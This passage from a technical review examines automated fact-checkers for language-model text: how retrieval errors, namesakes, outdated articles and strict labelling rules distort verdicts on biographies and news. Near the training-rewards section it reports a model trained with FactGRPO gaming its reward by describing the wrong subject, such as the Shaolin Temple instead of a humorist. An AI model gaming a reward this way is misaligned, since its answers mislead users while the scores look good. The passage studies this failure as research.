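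On FEVEROUS, VeGraph beat ProgramFC by 2 points on claims whose main difficulty was an ambiguous entity, but lost by 6 points on claims that needed several articles or sections. Pham and colleagues attribute the loss to ProgramFC's worked examples, which were written specifically for FEVEROUS. They add that these multi-page claims mostly require combining articles and seldom involve finding an unnamed entity.

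The choice of retriever affected VeGraph's scores, unlike in FActScore, where the page was fixed in advance. When VeGraph used only BM25, it scored 6 points lower on the multi-page FEVEROUS claims and 3 points lower on three-article HoVer claims.

### When the search returns the wrong name

About 30% of VeGraph's requests for an entity failed. The others returned a name, but sometimes the wrong one. One test claim describes an actress who made her drama film debut in *Friday Night Lights* and later starred in a thriller directed by McG. The actress is Amber Heard, but VeGraph's request for the actress who had made her debut in *Friday Night Lights* returned Connie Britton, and its verdict on the claim was wrong.

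VeGraph's rules make such a mistake hard to undo. When a question yields a name, the system marks the triplets behind the question as verified and does not check them again. It writes a new question only if the previous one returned no name. A second question based on the McG film might have exposed the mistake, but VeGraph did not write one because the first had already returned a name.

The same rule can produce a correct verdict without adequate evidence. In one example that Pham and colleagues present as a success, the claim is that an American animator and artist directed "Little Big Girl", an episode of *The Simpsons*. VeGraph's question was which American animator and artist had directed "a Simpsons episode", and the answer was David Silverman. The question left out the title, so the answer couldn't establish who directed that episode. VeGraph still treated the directing credit as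 verified and checked only that "Little Big Girl" was an episode of the series.

Human reviewers looked at 50 wrong verdicts for each kind of claim. Failing to identify an entity, or identifying the wrong one, accounted for 37% of errors on two-article claims, 53% on three-article claims and 45% on four-article claims. The other errors arose when the model built the graph or verified individual triplets.

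### When "not found" becomes "refuted"

If an entity is still unknown after five rounds, VeGraph labels the whole claim "refuted". Pham and colleagues explain that the label means insufficient information, but a reader will take it to mean that the evidence contradicts the claim. Suppose a text correctly states that the designer of the Tarn footbridge shared a prize with Ines Varga. If the search can't find the designer's name, VeGraph labels this true claim "refuted" without checking any evidence about the prize.

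The verification step has the same problem. Its prompt lets the model return an empty verdict when the documents are insufficient, but the published method has only two outcomes. If a claim contains even one triplet that VeGraph can't verify, it labels the whole claim "refuted".

The risk grows with the number of unknowns. If each one remained unresolved 5% of the time, independently, a true claim with three unknowns would be refuted 14% of the time for this reason alone. Pham and colleagues don't report how many claims ended this way, but the "no rounds" row gives a hint. VeGraph asks no questions in that setting, so no unknown can get a name. If the rule applied there as written, VeGraph refuted every claim that contained an unknown. It scored 43.6 on four-article claims, below the 50 expected from random guessing on a balanced set.

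HoVer can't show the harm in this rule because it has no separate label for missing evidence. Jiang and colleagues merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported" because people had trouble telling the two apart even when they had the evidence. When another annotator labelled a sample of 100 claims, 63% of the labels matched the majority choice with three categories and 90% matched with two. One difficult claim was that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. Evidence that he starred in one by an English director doesn't refute the claim, because he could have made another film that year.

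The rule doesn't change factual precision either, but it matters when someone acts on the verdict. An editing tool that rewrites refuted claims could replace a true statement with a false one, whereas a verdict of "not enough information" would lead it to search again or ask a person. VeGraph already records which entities it failed to identify, so it could return that label without extra searching.

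### EAVer: one search for a group of claims

Looking up each missing name takes many searches. VeGraph makes 3.9 to 5.6 searches per claim on average, depending on how many articles the claim needs, so a text with 20 such claims would need about 80 to 110. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by searching once for a group of related claims.

EAVer is a single language model trained to carry out the whole check. It first lists the claims in a text and gives each one a confidence level (high, medium or low) and a key that names its central entity or topic. Claims with the same key form a group, so claims about Einstein's prize, birthplace and nationality would all be grouped under the key "einstein".

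If the model has high confidence in every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. Otherwise, it runs one search, reads the top three results and writes a one-sentence memo of the evidence. It then judges every claim in the group, including those it was already confident about. The memo and search results stay in the model's context, so it can use them for later groups. EAVer can run at most eight searches per text.

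To teach this routine, Zheng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 produce 1,447 worked examples with real searches. Claude could see the correct labels while writing the examples, but the models trained on them could not. The best version of EAVer is based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

They tested EAVer on held-out texts from the VeriFastScore dataset, which also supplied its training examples, and on FaStFact-Bench, a separate set labelled by people. In the table, VeriFastScore also refers to a checker that searches once per sentence, and FIRE is a checker that can keep searching until it can decide on a claim. The "false support rate" is the share of unsupported claims that a checker accepts.

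| Checker | Searches per text | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench | False support rate, VeriFastScore | False support rate, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAVer | 3.1 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 41.6% | 35.9% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6 | 65.0 | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 63.4 | 69.3 | 64.0% | 48.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 56.6% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 65.1 | 72.2 | 68.8% | 42.1% |

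EAVer had the highest Macro-F1 on both sets and used 80% fewer searches than VeriFastScore, which searched the least among the other checkers that search. It still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Without training or search, Qwen3-8B accepted about 89% of them on each set, so EAVer's routine made the model much less likely to accept them.

Claude scored within 2 points of EAVer on FaStFact-Bench without any search, so a strong model can judge many of the benchmark's claims from memory. The benchmark is therefore not very sensitive to wrong source documents.

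### What the confidence levels reveal

Judging high-confidence claims from memory avoids using the wrong page, but it leaves no source to correct errors in that memory. On VeriFastScore, EAVer correctly judged 85.1% of high-confidence claims, 80.4% of low-confidence claims and only 67.3% of those in between.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims often concern familiar subjects, for which the model writes broad queries. Their example is "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a search may return pages that mention both years, and the date is easy to misread. Low-confidence claims often contain rare names or technical terms, which make the queries narrower and the matches better.

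But a rare term doesn't prevent every mistake. If a little-known person shares a name with a famous one, the model may be confident because of what it learned about the famous one. It would then judge a claim about Moss the engineer using information about Moss the footballer, and skip the search that might have corrected the mistake. The published accuracy figures don't separate out claims about people with shared names, so how often this happens is unknown.

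### Two central entities, or one wrong page

EAVer gives each claim exactly one key, which is awkward for a claim with two central entities, such as "Ines Varga shared the 2026 Corwen Prize with Daniel Moss". The paper gives no separate results for such claims, so the consequences have to be inferred from the design. If the key is Varga, the model judges the claim after a search chosen for her group. This may happen before EAVer has looked up Moss, because it handles groups in the order in which they first appear. A report on the ceremony would settle whether the two shared the prize, but a profile of Varga might not mention Moss. If the key is Moss, the search could return results about the footballer.

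EAVer can also merge people under one key, because its keys are short labels and, unlike D-FActScore, it doesn't link them to pages. If a text is about two men called Daniel Moss, EAVer could put both under "daniel_moss" and then use a single search for claims about both.

Sharing a search also has advantages. A group of claims about Moss may mention bridges, the Tarn footbridge and the prize, which gives the model more details for identifying the right man than a single claim would. When Zheng and colleagues removed grouping, the number of searches per text on FaStFact-Bench rose from 4.1 to 6.4, yet Macro-F1 fell from 74.1 to 71.8 and the false support rate rose from 35.9% to 39.4%. Grouping therefore saved searches and, on average, improved the verdicts. The experiment doesn't show what happened in groups where the shared search returned the wrong page.

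Such a mistake can affect the whole group, as it can in D-FActScore. Suppose a text has 20 claims in four groups of five, and each search has a 10% chance of returning the wrong page. The checker will judge an average of two claims against a wrong page whether it searches once per claim or once per group. But it will judge five or more claims against a wrong page in 34% of such texts if it searches once per group, compared with 4% if it searches once per claim, because a single bad group search affects five claims.

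The average score over many texts may be the same under both methods, but the score of any one text is less reliable when claims share a search. In this example, sharing a search makes the variance in the number of claims judged against a wrong page five times as large. Someone comparing two models would need five times as many texts to average out that part of the noise equally well.

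## The same biographies checked against Wikipedia and the web

The checkers compared so far differ in how they extract claims, search and judge, so the gaps between their scores can't show how much the source documents matter. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya and colleagues came closer to isolating the documents' effect by giving the same verifier the same biography claims twice, once with web search results and once with passages from the person's Wikipedia article. Switching sources changed the scores more than any of the five training methods they tested did.

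### From a fixed page to a search engine

FActScore can check each text against one page because someone picks the page beforehand. Answers to everyday requests have no preselected page, so *FactBench* (2024) adapted FActScore to match each claim to the five closest Wikipedia topics.

SAFE searches Google instead. After it rewrites the claims to stand alone, a language model discards those it labels irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, the model writes a query and reads the results, five times by default, then gives a verdict. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured about 28 minutes and $0.49 per response. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that the relevance filter removed 11% of 211 claims, but more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

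Song and colleagues built a simpler checker, VeriScore. Its extractor reads the neighbouring sentences, so it can name people and places without a separate rewriting step, and it skips opinions, advice and fiction. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim word for word and collects up to ten results. The verifier receives only the titles, links and snippets of the pages, and it accepts a claim only if they support every part of it.

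VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" whenever the search results don't support it, whether they contradict it or just don't settle it. Annotators judged 320 claims against their search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. The results were therefore inconclusive for about 94% of the claims that VeriScore's rule would count as unsupported.

### Claims too long for a query

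A claim works best as a query when it is short. Claims sampled from FActScore's biographies averaged 7 words. Claims that Song and colleagues took from GPT-4's answers to questions on a forum for popular explanations averaged 12, and the longest had 25.

Many long claims can't be shortened because they assert a connection. One example is the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A search might confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that one led to the other. Another is that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era, so the verifier rejected the claim.

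Song and colleagues conclude that long, complex claims often fail because the search doesn't return relevant documents. They base this on reading 80 claims alongside the search results, and they give no failure rate by length. Their smaller check of 15 inconclusive claims complicates this explanation. They opened the full web pages behind the snippets and, where that didn't help, searched further. Two claims were too vague to check, and a full page settled one. For the other 12, further searching found only weak evidence against one. If a person can't find a relevant document either, it may not exist, in which case a better search engine wouldn't help.

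Biographies avoid much of this difficulty because their claims are short and usually name a person. They are a favourable case for web search.

### Five training methods, two sources

Amatya and colleagues tested whether published methods for making models more factual work when someone else runs them. They trained the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each of five methods. Two, FLAME and FactAlign (Huang and Chen, 2024), train on answers that a checker has already graded. The other three, FactGRPO, FAITH and KnowRL (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), reward the model's own answers during training.

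Each model wrote biographies from the prompt "Tell me a bio of" and a name. The comparison covers 489 people who have a Wikipedia article and about whom every model gave an answer. For the web check, VeriScore's verifier read ten search results per claim. For the Wikipedia check, the software took the person's article from a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, cut it into 25-word windows, and used BM25 to choose which windows the same verifier would read.

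| Model | Claims per biography | Supported by the web | Precision on the web | Same verdict from both sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 72.9% |
| FLAME | 23.6 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 72.9% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.4% | 73.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 76.0% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 75.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.5% | 84.1% |

With Wikipedia as the source, the base model's supported claims fell from 12.0 to 5.5 per biography, and its precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Precision also fell by about 20 points for the other models that write long answers. FAITH kept the highest precision, but it answers in a word or two and makes less than one claim per person.

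The order of the models also changed. On the web, FLAME and FactGRPO were 1.3 and 0.9 points behind the base model. On Wikipedia both were ahead of it, FactGRPO significantly so. The base model lost 21.1 points in the switch to Wikipedia, so FLAME must have lost less than 19.8 and FactGRPO less than 20.2. A difference of about a point in their losses was enough to reverse the ranking. Both models write fewer claims than the base model, so they may keep to the central facts that an article is likely to include, though nobody tested this. The one clear difference among the models with long answers remained, with KnowRL's model significantly worse than the base model under both sources.

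The published averages allow a rough reconstruction of where the base model's 27.6 claims fall.

| | Article passages support the claim | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Web results support the claim | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| They don't | 0.5 | 15.1 |

The top row gives the two-fifths share mentioned earlier. Almost all of the gap between Wikipedia and the web comes from the seven claims per biography that only the web supports.

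### What could explain the seven claims

The simplest explanation is that the article doesn't contain the information. For example, only a newspaper's Wikipedia page could settle the claim about Zamfir Arbore. A search across all of Wikipedia could find such pages, and some evidence suggests that its results are much closer to those of a web search. Huang and Chen replaced Google in SAFE with a search over 33 million Wikipedia passages. Across answers, the number of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with the Google version's, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. Amatya and colleagues also found a similar gap between two models whether the checker searched the web or all of Wikipedia. On a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims, the model Huang and Chen released beat its base model by 2.7 points with the web and 3.1 points with Wikipedia.

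This doesn't prove that the one-article limit causes most of the gap. As with OpenFActScore, a high correlation is weak evidence about the level of the scores. The prompts in these tests were also about specific objects in 38 subject areas, which Wikipedia may cover better than it covers little-known people.

Passage retrieval may explain another part. In the audit described below, people saw up to ten windows from each article. If the verifier received the same ten, it had at most 250 words, compared with about 950 in FActScore. Such short windows also separate sentences from the name of the person they describe. "He moved to Leeds in 1998" shares few words with a claim that uses the man's full name, so BM25 may rank it low. Giving the verifier the whole article would show how much retrieval matters, but the comparison didn't include that test.

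Some of the seven claims may not be about the person, because the models sometimes pad a biography with true statements about something else, which the web also supports. Filtering for relevance reduced the base model's web-supported claims from 12.0 to 10.6. Padding can therefore explain at most 1.4 of the seven, and probably fewer, because the filter also removes relevant claims.

The web can also be the source that is wrong. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) found fewer documents by following links from a Wikidata entry to its Wikipedia article and that article's references than by searching the web. The linked documents were already tied to the right entity, but the search results could be about a different one. A web page about another Diego Suarez might support a claim about the garden designer of that name, while the designer's own article rightly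 would not. When the two sources are compared, this error looks the same as a gap in the article's coverage, because in both cases the web supports the claim and the article doesn't.

### Two annotators and 300 claims

For the audit, two of the study's authors independently labelled the same 300 claims, 50 from each model, without seeing the automatic verdicts. Two thirds of the claims came from biographies and the rest from answers to other factual requests. The annotators saw the prompt, the sentence around each claim and the search results, and for biographies they also saw the article passages. The audit helps with namesakes because the annotators did not count evidence about another person with the same name for or against a claim.

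They agreed on 78% of the web labels. Among the 203 claims they agreed on, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. These percentages imply that VeriScore accepted about 122 claims, four of them wrongly, and rejected about 81 claims, 28 of them wrongly.

If 3% of the acceptances are wrong for any reason, they make up less than 0.4 of the base model's 12 web-supported claims. Namesakes that a reader could recognise from the snippets therefore account for only a small part of the seven-claim gap. Others may have gone unnoticed, since a two-line snippet can support a claim without showing that it describes a different person. The 97% also excludes claims the annotators disagreed on, which are probably the harder ones.

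Only 65% of the rejections were correct, which suggests a much larger problem with false rejection. The annotators could use only the evidence on the screen, so the search results already supported each of the 28 wrongly rejected claims, and accepting them would not have required better retrieval. The annotators also couldn't identify claims that were rejected because a supporting document was missing, so the share of wrong rejections is probably higher than 35% when measured against everything on the web.

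The web check accepted 12.0 of the base model's 27.6 claims per biography and rejected 15.6. If 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the rejected ones are in fact supported, the total is about 17 claims, which would raise the score from 43% to 62%. The 43% pools all claims, while the 35.1% in the table averages the scores of individual biographies. The rates used in the correction come from all six models and two kinds of prompt, so the corrected score is only a rough illustration. Amatya and colleagues also conclude that VeriScore's precision is, if anything, an underestimate.

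This checker's individual "supported" verdicts are strong evidence, but its "unsupported" verdicts are weak. Deleting every claim it marks "unsupported" would remove, from a typical biography by the base model, five or six claims that are actually supported.

The same annotators also judged the article passages. Where they agreed, they confirmed 76% of the Wikipedia check's acceptances and 78% of its rejections. They found support in the passages for the other 22% of rejected claims, so part of the drop on Wikipedia came from verifier errors rather than the choice of document. These figures are based on 142 claims.

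Zhao and colleagues had three annotators label 786 biography claims, and let them search the whole web. FActScore, using a single page, agreed with the majority label on 70.0% of the claims, and SAFE agreed on 84.5%. Their own checker reached 89.3% by trying a Wikipedia page first and searching Google only for claims that the page didn't support. Accepting a claim that either source supports should reduce false rejections, but it also gives a false claim two chances to be wrongly accepted.

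High agreement with the annotators can hide that problem when most claims are true. In the same paper, biographies by GPT-4o scored between 90% and 95% under the combined checker. If a similar share of the 786 test claims were true, a checker that accepted every claim would have agreed with the annotators about as often as the best checker did.

### When the verdict becomes a training reward

Developers also use these checkers to train models, and then a source error affects what the model learns. KnowRL is trained on short questions, and its reward has three parts:

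R = format + correctness + factuality.

An answer gets +1 or −1 for its format. It gets +2 for being correct, +1 for declining to answer and −1 for being wrong. The factuality part, between 0 and 1, is the share of claims in the model's reasoning that Wikipedia text supports. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

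A = (R − μ) / σ.

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If part of the reward is the same for every answer in the group, it cancels out.

The factuality part needs a Wikipedia page, so Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o in advance to extract up to two entities from each training question, then matched them to a copy of Wikipedia. They left out questions that didn't identify their subject, such as one asking who would play Mr. Gray in "the film".

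Amatya and colleagues found that the factuality part gave no signal on free-form prompts, because it looks up Wikipedia pages by title and these prompts don't supply titles. The format part gave no signal either, because the model never produced the expected tags. Only the judgement of the answer could distinguish good responses from bad ones.

This failure concerns free-form prompts and doesn't mean that the factuality part was empty in KnowRL's original training. However, the released code had a different fault that removed the opening reasoning tag before the factuality check. This cut the average number of extracted claims from 11.8 to 5.3 and left two fifths of responses with none. A response without claims gets a factuality reward of zero, even if its reasoning is accurate.

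Even with matched pages, the benefit of the factuality part is uncertain. Ren and colleagues trained versions of a model with different rewards and tested each on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. With the format reward alone, 74.0% of the answers were wrong. Adding factuality raised this to 80.7%, while adding correctness instead lowered it to 60.7%. With all three parts, 57.7% were wrong. On 300 Chinese questions, 58.3% of answers were wrong with the full reward and 41.0% without the factuality part. Much of that difference arose because the model trained without factuality declined more questions.

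A wrong page would do more harm than a missing one, because its effect doesn't cancel. Suppose two answers about Daniel Moss the engineer get the same format and correctness rewards, but the checker uses the footballer's page. The first answer's reasoning describes the engineer correctly, and the page supports one of its four claims. The second answer's reasoning mixes in the footballer's career, and the page supports three of its four claims. The second answer gets the higher reward, so training favours confusing the two men. Dividing by σ can also give a small difference in reward a large effect when the answers are otherwise equal.

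False rejections can distort training even when the page is right. Huang and Chen treat a sentence as a good example only if the checker supports every claim in it. If the checker wrongly rejects each true claim 10% of the time, independently, it will mark a fully correct sentence with four claims as bad 34% of the time, compared with 10% for a sentence with one claim. The training could therefore discourage detailed sentences because they give the checker more chances to make a mistake.

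Web search creates a different incentive in FactGRPO. The main part of its reward is S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number that the search results support, so a model can score well on this part by describing the wrong subject. When asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, a model trained this way said it might have no information on him and described the Shaolin Temple in China instead. The answer scored 0.84 on this part of the reward. Another biography, of Rangi Te Kanawa, turned into an account of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

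Both examples come from a first run whose reward had no separate term for relevance. A second run with that term behaved much the same, since the term can add at most 0.1. The search may well have found the right pages for the claims in these answers, because the claims really were about the temple and the soprano. A check against the humorist's own article would probably have rejected the sentences about the temple, along with any true details about him that the article leaves out.

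## News-style text: JSFactCheckBench and NewsBench

Web search works comparatively well for biographies, because most of their claims are short, name one person and concern facts that seldom change. News is harder in all three respects. This sentence comes from an invented report dated 25 November 2026:

> Priya Nair, the chief executive of Halden Rail, met the transport minister in Leeds on Tuesday after a derailment near Selby injured nine passengers.

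The sentence involves two people, a company, a meeting and an accident. No single page covers them all, and some claims may need several documents. The date matters even for claims that don't mention one, because the chief executive and the minister can both lose their jobs. If another train derailed near Selby in 2023, a search may return reports of that accident. Reports of the new one may also conflict, because some outlets will correct an early injury count while others leave it online.

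### An accurate article that refutes a true claim

Suppose Priya Nair was Halden Rail's finance director until March 2026, when she succeeded Tomas Berg as chief executive. The extractor produces the claim "Priya Nair is the chief executive of Halden Rail", and the checker uses that exact sentence as its search query. One of the top results is an October 2025 article reporting that "Halden Rail's chief executive, Tomas Berg, and its finance director, Priya Nair, presented the annual results". It ranks high because it contains her name, the company and the job title. A report on this week's derailment that calls her "the head of the rail company" shares fewer words with the claim.

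The verifier reads the old article correctly. A company normally has one chief executive, and the article names Berg as chief executive and gives Nair a different job. Without the article's date, "refuted" is a reasonable verdict. The article was accurate when it came out, but the claim is true now, so the verdict is a false rejection.

The same article can also cause false support. A language model trained on text from 2025 may well write that Berg is the chief executive, and the old article supports that claim. This is a particular danger with facts that change, because the model may have learned the outdated fact from the same articles that the checker later finds.

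To avoid both errors, the verifier needs the date the claim refers to and the publication date of the article. If the claim is about November 2026 and the article is from October 2025, the verifier should return "not enough information", since Nair could have replaced Berg in between. It needs a newer document to return "supported".

How quickly an article becomes outdated depends on the facts it reports. If people hold a post for *T* years on average and leave at a constant rate, an article that is *a* years old names the wrong person with probability 1 − e^(−*a*/*T*). A one-year-old article is therefore wrong 18% of the time for chief executives who stay five years on average, and 39% of the time for ministers who stay two.

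Always choosing the newest document would not solve the problem, because some claims are about the past. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research on legal texts in which a search limited to current laws returned the wrong version of a provision. It also cites a study by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that outdated documents led a model to abandon correct answers. Stating when the old evidence had stopped applying helped the larger models. Ahmed and colleagues studied models that write answers, but a verifier could make the same mistake.

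### When search makes true claims look false

In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) measured how search results affect verdicts on generated news. They had two language models write 92 news stories from prompts that contained deliberate mistakes, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. They extracted the claims and added the missing context by hand, so errors in those steps can't explain the results. GPT-4o then judged the 697 claims from its own stories, first without search results and then with up to five per claim.

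| Verdict | All 697 claims | 165 true claims | 532 false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, from memory | 49% | 87% | 38% |
| Correct, with search | 69% | 67% | 70% |
| Wrong, from memory | 4.7% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| Wrong, with search | 13% | 15% | 13% |
| No verdict, from memory | 45% | 11% | 56% |
| No verdict, with search | 16% | 18% | 16% |

The table leaves out a few correct verdicts that GPT-4o gave for the wrong reasons. Search raised the overall share of correct verdicts by 20 points, but all the gain came from false claims. For true claims, the share of correct verdicts fell from 87% to 67%, and the share of wrong ones rose from 2.4% to 15%. At these rates, search would reduce correct verdicts on any text where more than about 62% of the claims are true. The stories were mostly false by design, so they made search look more useful than it would be for an ordinary, mostly accurate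 report.

Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts made with search to irrelevant results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing. When the search found nothing, GPT-4o often guessed instead of declining to answer. Yao and colleagues suspect that it treated the empty list of results as evidence that the claim was false.

Without search, GPT-4o did worse on claims from less widely covered stories. It failed to give a correct and properly reasoned verdict on 80% of claims from local stories, compared with 39% of claims from national or international ones. It also did worse on claims about events than on claims about lasting facts, such as a player's nationality.

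Yao and colleagues argue that news is harder to check than FActScore's biographies because no existing source covers new events. They didn't test biographies, though, and none of the studies discussed here compares news with biographies using the same checker. The evidence that news is harder is therefore indirect: the many irrelevant search results, the poor results on local stories and events, and the effects of dates described below.

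### JSFactCheckBench: claims with a reference time

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese test set that gives every claim a reference time. The claims come from answers to 85 questions about misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Eleven language models supplied two answers per question, which yielded 1,913 claims.

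For each claim, a language model wrote a search query, and the software kept up to ten pages from 1,397 approved web domains. The domains belong to government bodies, universities, companies and established media, or are sites that Japanese Wikipedia repeatedly cites on subjects such as politics and disasters. Niwa and colleagues excluded two fact-checking sites because the sites' articles might reveal the verdict. Three professional annotators then judged each claim as of the date the software collected the pages, unless the claim gave another date.

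Many of these claims are not about breaking news. The answers to 46% of the 85 questions can change, but only 21 answers can change within a year. Another 18 questions concern things that change more slowly, such as laws. The largest topic is medicine and health, where a question such as whether drinking baking soda cures cancer can be answered without recent news. The test set is therefore more informative about changing facts and open-web evidence in general than about recent events.

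### Finding pages is not finding evidence

The search found at least one approved page for all but two (0.1%) of the 1,913 claims, yet the annotators labelled 559 claims (29.2%) "not enough information". A developer who measured only how often the search returned a page would think retrieval had almost never failed.

The 29.2% already reflects a rule that favored definite verdicts. If one of the three annotators chose "supported" or "refuted" and the others chose "not enough information", the claim received the definite verdict. A claim therefore kept the "not enough information" label only if none of the three found evidence that settled it. But that evidence may exist elsewhere on the web. The search skipped PDF files, which governments often use for statistics, and the annotators could not use paywalled pages or follow links.

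Some claims in the test set are true because something did not happen, such as the claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced extreme heat starting in April 2024. Annotators labelled such a claim "supported" if none of the candidate pages mentioned an announcement. This is a sensible way to handle claims that no page would state directly, but it makes the label depend on the search. If the search missed an announcement, annotators would label a false claim "supported".

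Two more annotators checked the existing labels of 50 claims and reached 94% agreement with them. They read the same passages as the original annotators, so the check shows that people interpret a passage alike, but not that the passage came from the right page or was still up to date.

### What happens when models choose the source

Niwa and colleagues tested six language models on the 1,738 claims with a definite label or "not enough information". Four are open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the other two are GPT-5.1 from OpenAI and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model judged the claims with four kinds of evidence:

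- no evidence at all,
- the short passage that the annotators had quoted,
- an extract of up to 6,000 characters from the same page, or
- extracts of up to 600 characters from each candidate page.

The table gives Macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Each cell lists the score without the reference time first, then the score with it.

| Model | No evidence | Quoted passage | One long extract | Several pages |
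|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 44.4 / 41.8 | 69.1 / 68.4 | 56.9 / 58.2 | 45.8 / 52.1 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 46.3 / 43.7 | 69.5 / 66.6 | 67.0 / 65.4 | 62.2 / 62.2 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 48.5 / 47.4 | 75.2 / 74.1 | 67.0 / 67.5 | 62.4 / 61.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 49.0 / 48.9 | 72.4 / 74.5 | 62.9 / 66.4 | 58.1 / 58.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.9 / 55.7 | 77.0 / 77.6 | 70.1 / 71.6 | 70.0 / 70.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 60.0 / 59.3 | 75.3 / 76.1 | 71.8 / 72.6 | 70.5 / 70.7 |

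The best and worst scores were 8 points apart when the models read the quoted passage without a reference time, and 25 points apart when they had to choose among several pages. Niwa and colleagues conclude that a test that supplies the deciding passage does not measure the ability on which the models differ most.

The direction of this result is convincing, but its size depends heavily on one model, Llama-3.1-Swallow. Without that model, the gap grows from 7.5 to 12.4 points. With all six models and a stated reference time, it grows from 11.0 to 18.6 points. The gap less than doubles in both cases.

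Every model scored lower, by 2.5 to 12.2 points, when it read a long extract instead of the quoted passage. With several pages instead of one long extract, the open models lost another 4.6 to 11.1 points, while GPT-5.1 lost 0.1 and Sonnet 5 lost 1.3. The two commercial models were therefore good at picking the right source when it was among the pages they were given.

In this test, whenever the annotators had quoted a page, its extract was centred on the quoted passage, so the prompt always contained the deciding text. The experiment therefore measures how well a model ignores the wrong pages, but not how often a real search engine misses the right one.

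### What the reference time changed

Stating the reference time had no consistent effect. The largest change was a gain of 6.3 points for Llama-3.1-Swallow with several pages as evidence. Mistral-Nemo-Ja gained 3.5 points with one long extract, but Qwen3-Swallow lost 2.9 with the quoted passage. These three models each had a statistically significant change with at least one kind of evidence, while LLM-jp-4, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 had none.

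Niwa and colleagues suggest that some models may link their knowledge to particular dates and adjust their judgements accordingly, while others use the same knowledge whatever the date. The effects may also be small because the prompt gives each page's web address and an extract, but no separate publication date. With this prompt, a verifier would have the date of the claim about Nair, November 2026, but might have no way to detect that the article about Berg is a year old. The scores also combine changeable facts with fixed ones, which could hide a benefit for the changeable ones.

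Adding the original question and the full answer had a much larger effect. With several pages and a reference time, LLM-jp-4 fell from 61.8 to 38.9, and the other open models also lost many points, while GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 each lost less than two. The open models began accepting far too many claims. With the quoted passage, the share of claims that LLM-jp-4 labeled "supported" rose from 54% to 93%, although the prompt warned that the answer might be wrong. News claims often need context to identify the event, and methods such as DnDScore supply it to the verifier. These results suggest that a small verifier may treat that context as evidence.

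An average over all claims can also hide errors on the most important ones. Only a quarter of the claims directly answer the question, and all six models judged these less accurately than the supplementary claims. With one long extract, for example, Sonnet 5 correctly judged 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the supplementary claims.

### NewsBench: judging answers by the date they were written

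JSFactCheckBench checks whether a claim was true when the software collected the evidence. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the date the model wrote its answer. The difference matters for a text that was accurate when written but has since become outdated. Checking it against a later date shows whether readers can still rely on it, but the date of writing gives a fairer test of the model.

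NewsBench tests how well AI systems answer questions about politics and current events. It has 3,135 prompts, about a third of them on current events, and its creators replace roughly 500 each month. It scores answers on factuality, neutrality and the quality of their sources. To score factuality, an AI agent built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 judges each claim extracted from an answer. The agent has access to the prompt, the full answer and the date of the answer, and it can search the web.

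The verdict is either "true" or "false". The guidelines reserve "false" for claims that the evidence clearly contradicts, so an unclear case counts as "true". FActScore treats missing evidence the opposite way, so many source errors have the reverse effect there. In the earlier example, 80% of the text's claims were true and the checker found the right document for 70% of the claims, which gave a score of 58.7% under a stricter rule. Under the lenient rule, if the documents for the other 30% are all unrelated and settle nothing, the checker accepts those claims and the text scores 86%. The lenient rule does not prevent the error caused by the article about Berg, because that article seems to contradict the claim outright.

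### How far the NewsBench labels can be trusted

Specialists with fact-checking experience labelled about 300 held-out claims. They often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.39 where 1 would be perfect, and senior experts settled the disagreements. According to Wilde and colleagues, most disputes were about how strictly to read a claim rather than about the facts. One such claim was that "most states" openly say that the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit.

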